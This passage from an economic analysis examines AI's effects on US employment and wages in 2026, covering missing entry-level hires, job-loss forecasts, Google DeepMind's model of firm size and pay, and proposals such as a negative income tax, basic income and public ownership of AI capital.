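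In November the US economy lost 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected it to gain about 90,000. Unemployment still fell, to 4.0%, because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, put the labour force's decline over the year at a million people. Economists he quoted disagreed about whether the figures showed full employment or a stalled job market. With fewer people available, a low unemployment rate is a weaker sign than usual that jobs are easy to find. Spending on AI also creates work, and Rainey credits it with helping manufacturing add 13,000 jobs that month.

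In October, job openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, both of which employ many people in occupations exposed to AI. These increases do not fit a simple account of AI eliminating office work, but one month's figures are weak evidence, and the overall hiring rate did not change.

### Why there has been no wave of layoffs

Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs think AI's damage to jobs has been delayed. In their outlook for 2027, described in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026), they expect another year of low hiring and low firing before AI has a larger impact. They base this view on past recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerical work and machine operation, fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. A firm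 may keep staff it no longer needs until a downturn forces it to cut costs. A lack of layoffs is therefore not evidence against this view until a recession comes, and Goldman does not forecast one for 2027.

Another view is that AI is already reducing hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The study found that the US had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place." White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

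Of the 1.5 million, only 700,000 is an actual fall in employment. The rest assumes that the old trend would have continued, which a shrinking labour force makes less likely. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. They also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% lower than usual, while it hardly changed across the whole economy. This modest drop supports the Stanford result from a different source.

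The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to behave like a "normal technology" that changes work gradually. Narayanan told Fortune that AI will do for mental work what cranes did for lifting: people still build skyscrapers but no longer carry the steel. He also expects checking and supervision to take up more of each job as AI does more of the core work. The Danish study partly supports this view, since workers there were already checking AI's output. But it also shows that chatbots spread quickly, so the slow step seems to be reorganising work around them, as Coyle and Manyika have both argued.

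For now, the evidence for missing hires is the strongest of the three, at least for young people in exposed jobs at larger firms. Nobody yet knows how many of those hires AI prevented. If the gap kept growing after interest rates fell and hiring elsewhere picked up, the main rival explanations would be much weaker.

### Forecasts of job loss

In October 2026 the Goldman economist Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could displace up to 9% of workers during the transition. The McKinsey Global Institute projected that 6 to 16 million US workers may have to change occupation by 2035, about 7% of current employees at the midpoint. The first figure measures displacement and the second measures changes of occupation, and neither is a forecast of the unemployment rate. Someone who loses a job counts as displaced whether they find another within weeks or never work again.

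Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Eighteen months later, unemployment is 4.0%. In the Stanford data, employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups of occupations has fallen by about 11% since November 2022. Amodei has since put more weight on the possibility that demand will grow. If AI does 90% of a job, he said in 2026, "everyone does the 10% of the job", so cheaper work could lead to more of it. Fortune (2026) described both him and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as having walked back their predictions. Fairlie and Wu note that Altman has said he expected AI to have displaced more people by now.

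The five-year period in Amodei's warning ends in May 2030, so the warning could still come true. Unemployment would have to rise by six percentage points in about three and a half years to reach even the bottom of his range. The employment data show no sign of a rise that large, but they mostly reflect the effects of weaker AI than firms can buy today. According to Frank and colleagues, the length of tasks that leading models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every three months since 2024.

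## 2026: who receives the gains, and proposals for sharing them

Job counts cannot show who benefits from AI, because total employment can stay almost the same while AI raises some workers' pay and lowers others', or moves income from workers to owners of capital and from one country to another.

### Between workers

The best-known evidence that AI can narrow gaps between workers comes from a study of customer support agents by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. An AI assistant suggested replies while the agents chatted with customers. Novices gained most, while the most experienced agents gained little, apparently because the assistant passed on what the best agents already did.

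The study measured output, and pay doesn't necessarily rise with output. Suppose a novice solves two problems an hour and an expert solves four. If AI raises the novice to three and leaves the expert at four, the employer could pay novices more, or could stop paying much more for experience.

In theory, AI could widen or narrow the pay gap between skilled and less skilled workers. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, cite research showing that AI narrows it if AI can stand in for skilled workers more easily than less skilled workers can. Yet in three of their own four scenarios for the US economy, all the extra income goes to the richest fifth of people. They chose the scenarios as illustrations and did not assign them probabilities.

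AI could also erode expertise by removing the jobs in which people acquire it, even if AI assistants make today's novices better at their work. Employers already have a reason to train too few people, because a trained junior may leave for a rival. Training is still worthwhile because juniors do enough useful work, but if AI takes over that work, training becomes mostly a cost. Dynan and colleagues suggest that governments might then encourage or subsidise employers to coordinate their training. Weak hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI already gives some reason to worry, though a shortage of experienced staff would take years to appear.

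### Between workers and owners

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reportedly put the labour share at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. AI probably explains little of the fall up to then. The share had been falling gradually since about 2000, long before chatbots, and the Danish study of exposed occupations found no effect on earnings up to the end of 2024.

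AI could have a much larger effect later. In Dynan and colleagues' most extreme scenario, productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than officially projected, the number of workers falls by 6%, and owners of capital in the richest fifth receive all the extra income. After thirty years, the shares of income going to labour and capital have nearly reversed.

### Between countries

A country needs electricity, internet access and computing power before its people can gain much from AI, and poor countries lag far behind in internet access. But access alone would not determine who gains. If a company in a poor country employs 1,000 people to answer calls for American firms, and those firms switch to an American AI service, the poor country loses the wages and the tax on them, while the AI service's profits go to the United States. People in the poor country may still benefit from cheap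 AI tutors or medical advice, but their government has less money to help the 1,000 workers.

Most proposals for sharing the gains work through national taxes and benefits, so they would not reach those workers. Dynan and colleagues deal only with the US budget and leave out trade and other countries. A government without AI companies of its own could instead buy shares in foreign ones, if it had the money.

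### How pay could fall before employment

An economic model from Google DeepMind shows how AI could reduce pay while everyone stays in work. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) treat the economy as a set of competing firms that can hire people, run copies of an AI, or both. Every worker, human or AI, has two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at tasks such as coding and writing, and it raises output per worker in a firm of any size. Coordination is the ability to work with others, and it determines how large a firm can grow before meetings, handoffs and conflicting aims outweigh the benefits of dividing the work.

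In their numerical example, the most productive size for a firm is

best size = 1.75 / (1 − coordination) − 1

With a coordination score of 0.75, which most people in the example have, the best firm size is 6 workers. At 0.95 it is 34, and at 0.99 it is 174. Once the score reaches 1, output per worker keeps rising however large the firm grows.

The model therefore has two thresholds. An AI passes the competence threshold when it is better than every human at every task, and the coordination threshold when its score exceeds 1. It might pass either one first.

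The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The coordinators are poor at both coding and writing but good at helping others work together. A coder working alone has a competence of only 1.8, because the formula penalises the weaker skill. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers has a competence of 5. Such teams can outperform an AI that is better than the average person, which is one reason people keep their jobs at first. The table gives wages as multiples of the cost of running one copy of the AI.

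| AI available to firms | Coders' and writers' wage | Coordinators' wage | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| As good as the average person | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Better than everyone at tasks, average at coordination | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |

Before AI arrives, coders and writers are scarce and earn 4.15, far more than the 0.25 they could earn outside these firms. Firms can copy AI without limit for the cost of the computing, and competition pushes the product's price down to the cost of making it with AI. The first AI in the table cuts coders' and writers' pay by 30%, but they still earn well over 0.25, so they keep working. Imas concluded on Substack that AI's impact would probably appear "in wages before market structure or employment".

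If workers have good alternatives, job losses may come with the pay cuts instead of after them. When Imas and colleagues raise the value of what workers can get elsewhere from 0.25 to 1 and gradually improve the AI's coordination, all twelve coders and writers lose their jobs at once, at a coordination score of about 0.85. At that point AI-only firms can undercut human firms whose workers will not accept less than 1.

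Once AI passes the coordination threshold, one giant AI firm takes over the large market in the example. Human coders and writers survive in a smaller market that cannot support a firm of that size. Some or all of the coordinators lose their jobs. AI does not seem close to this threshold. The paper cites Noam Brown of OpenAI, who attributes less than 10% of recent AI breakthroughs to agents working together.

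Imas and colleagues call their formula a little "ad hoc" and stress that the results are scenarios, not forecasts. All three work at Google DeepMind, which also published an essay version, *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, through its institute. The data so far do not clearly support wages moving before employment. In the US payroll records, young people's employment in exposed jobs has already fallen, and the Census Bureau paper on new graduates found lower employment and lower earnings at the same time.

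### Keeping people in work

Some proposals are meant to keep people employed, so that they receive their share of the gains as pay. Governments could encourage firms to use AI that helps workers, such as the customer-support assistant, instead of AI that replaces them. According to Daron Acemoglu and others, whose research Dynan and colleagues cite, the US tax code favours spending on machines over employing people. Abolishing payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing someone by about 15%. But those taxes fund state pensions and health care for older people, and many Americans support both programmes because they think workers have earned them. Funding them from general taxation could weaken that support.

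Training is less controversial, but its record is poor, as the American programmes for workers displaced by trade showed. Training also works only if employers want the new skills for long enough to justify the time spent learning them. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* recommends expanding programmes that help people find and keep jobs. It warns that up to 90% of job losses from automation may come in the first year of a recession, when retrained workers would find few vacancies.

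Wage insurance pays workers part of their lost earnings when they have to take a lower-paid job. If it covered half the loss, a worker whose pay fell from $40,000 to $20,000 would receive $10,000 a year for as long as the insurance lasted. It would not help a graduate who never got a first job, and the US evidence suggests that reduced hiring is the main problem so far.

If jobs became permanently scarce, the government could create them. In the 1930s, two US programmes each employed about 3 million people, out of a labour force of about 50 million. Construction now needs more skill and equipment than it did then, so Dynan and colleagues suggest jobs caring for children and older people instead. Some kinds of care need little training, and many families cannot afford care.

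People seem to value work for more than the money. In a survey of 12,000 Americans, 67% thought a future in which robots did most jobs would be mostly bad, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. Asked how people should get an income in such a future, 39% chose guaranteed public jobs and 31% chose a monthly payment to every adult. In an experiment in a refugee camp, two-thirds of those given work were willing to keep doing it for a time without pay. However, part of this value may come from social expectations. Long-term unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although they still had no job. Being out of work might therefore hurt less if working became less common.

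### A negative income tax

Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas, economists at Google DeepMind, favour a negative income tax, a cash payment to people on low incomes that shrinks gradually as their earnings rise. Their paper *Economic Policy for AGI* compares 24 labour, welfare and tax policies under conditions ranging from a mild shock to an economy that hardly needs human labour. An essay of the same name covers 11 policies and considers their effects on people's welfare and democratic power, how well each would last in different futures, and whether governments could carry it out.

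The paper recommends a phased, "least regret" plan, meaning one that should work reasonably well however AI affects the economy. It starts with a negative income tax and adds targeted support for industries. The tax suits this aim because payments rise without a new law if pay collapses, while few extra people qualify if AI does little damage to pay.

If the government guarantees everyone $12,000 a year and withdraws 40 cents for each dollar earned, payments stop at earnings of $30,000, because 40% of $30,000 is $12,000.

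| Earnings | Payment | Total income before other taxes |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $10,000 | $8,000 | $18,000 |
| $20,000 | $4,000 | $24,000 |
| $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |

A worker whose pay falls from $40,000 to $20,000 receives $4,000, a fifth of the loss, and one whose pay falls from $100,000 to $50,000 receives nothing. The policy puts a floor under incomes, but it would not compensate most office workers for a large pay cut, and it gives nobody a share in the profits from AI.

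The payment can also discourage work. In the example, someone who earns another $1,000 keeps $600, before other taxes. Withdrawing the payment more slowly would strengthen the incentive to work but cost more. At 20 cents per dollar, payments would continue up to earnings of $60,000. In studies of unconditional payments, people have reduced their work by modest to moderate amounts, but many of those payments were small or made decades ago. If AI had left too few jobs for everyone who wanted one, it would matter less if fewer people looked for work.

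Cost is a more serious objection to a universal basic income, which pays everyone the same amount whatever they earn. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. A negative income tax needs a much smaller budget because high earners receive nothing. But this comparison overstates the difference, because a government could recover the basic income from high earners through tax.

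Either policy becomes harder to fund if income moves from wages to profits. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9% of their income in tax, but that the extra capital income from AI would be taxed at only about 15%. In their most extreme scenario, faster growth still reduces federal debt after thirty years by an amount equal to 49% of GDP. If the same gains went to both workers and owners in the richest fifth, the government would collect much more tax, and the reduction would be 94% of GDP.

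Suppose the worker in the example had paid 20% tax on the lost $20,000 of pay. The government loses $4,000 in revenue and has to pay out another $4,000. If the $20,000 becomes profit taxed at 15%, the government gets back $3,000 and is $5,000 worse off. It would have to tax the profit at 40% to break even.

Governments could raise existing taxes on capital, tax large fortunes, or tax spending above a certain level. All three have drawbacks. For example, higher taxes on capital discourage investment, and companies can move their profits abroad unless countries act together. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood expect governments to rely more on consumption taxes as capital's share of income approaches 100%, a much higher share than most evidence supports. Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, lists affiliations with the Anthropic Institute and his university, and states that the views are his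 own.

The method behind the DeepMind ranking is also weak. The paper used several AI agents to evaluate the policies. Agents built on similar models are likely to share the same assumptions, so their agreement would add little evidence, as with the automation forecasts of the 2010s. No country has been through the more extreme scenarios, so nobody can check the scores against results. The case for a negative income tax therefore has to rest on how the policy works. Dynan and colleagues at Harvard and Brookings also conclude that policies suited to many futures would be especially valuable, but they do not single out a negative income tax.

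### Who should own the capital

A negative income tax does not change who owns capital. If most income eventually comes from machines, people without capital would depend on the government continuing to tax those who have it. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, a newsletter article from the research group Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) order the alternatives by how much control each gives citizens over the capital itself.

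Proposals for sharing the gains differ in how much power they give citizens. Private charity gives them none. Under a universal basic income, their only power is their vote, which can influence how the state taxes and regulates firms. A sovereign wealth fund gives them somewhat more, because the state owns shares on their behalf and can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. Alaska's fund pays dividends to residents, while Norway's helps to fund public services. Under universal basic capital, citizens own the shares themselves, perhaps with limits on selling them. Trammell and Ho go furthest, imagining that each citizen has a switch that could shut down some of the machines. They offer this as an illustration and acknowledge the danger of building such switches into essential equipment.

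The argument for going beyond cash is that people without work could lose the political power to protect their payments. Workers have been able to press for votes and benefits partly because they could strike. If firms no longer needed them, they would lose that power, and a later government might cut their payments. Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic, since rich countries already support many people who do not work, especially the elderly. But retired people usually have savings, past contributions and working relatives who expect the same treatment later, so their example may not apply to a whole population without work.

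Trammell and Ho give several reasons for the state to invest on people's behalf instead of giving them cash that they could use to buy shares. Some people would save too little or invest badly, and a large fund can reach investments that small savers cannot. Wide ownership may also protect everyone from a few owners with too much political power, but no individual buyer has much reason to pay for that shared benefit.

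The main difficulty with an ownership plan is the amount of capital it requires. At a return of 4% a year, a person would need $300,000 of capital to receive $12,000. No government could soon give every citizen that much, so the plan would have to start small and grow with the value of AI companies. Until it had grown, people who lost pay would still need cash. If AI proved less profitable than expected, the shares would pay little, and a tax on AI profits would also raise little.

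### Preparing before the losses arrive

Dex Hunter-Torricke, a former DeepMind executive, has said "there is no plan" for the economic transition. The Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, a guide to policy proposals, makes the same criticism of governments. The criticism is fair if a plan means laws and money ready for large-scale job loss, but there are many proposals. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), for example, sorts measures to help workers into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts".

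AI companies have written some of the proposals. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties the response to the level of unemployment. At 10%, the company would prioritize more generous unemployment insurance, with extra help for the industries affected. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, it would consider new taxes, along with basic income, sovereign wealth funds or shared ownership, though it is less certain what would work. The company also suggests paying firms, or giving them other incentives, to spread job losses over a longer period. Companies that sell AI have an interest in persuading the public that governments can manage its effects, and they would bear part of the cost of any tax on their profits.

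Unemployment may be a poor trigger for such a plan. In Google DeepMind's model, pay can fall while everyone stays in work, and graduates who settle for worse jobs do not count as unemployed. A government that waited for 10% unemployment could miss both. A negative income tax responds directly to low earnings, but it would not respond to a fall from $60,000 to $40,000.

Governments would also need time to build any of these systems. The research organisation RAND ran 26 exercises between April 2025 and May 2026 in which people from government, business and civil society responded to imagined economic crises caused by AGI. Sytsma (2026) reports in *Infinite Potential* that participants in nearly every exercise warned that job losses could overwhelm existing benefits. Because they were responding to invented events, their warnings cannot show that such a crisis is likely. The warnings do give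 a reason to set up the payment system early, since a government could start with small payments and increase them within weeks if pay began to fall.
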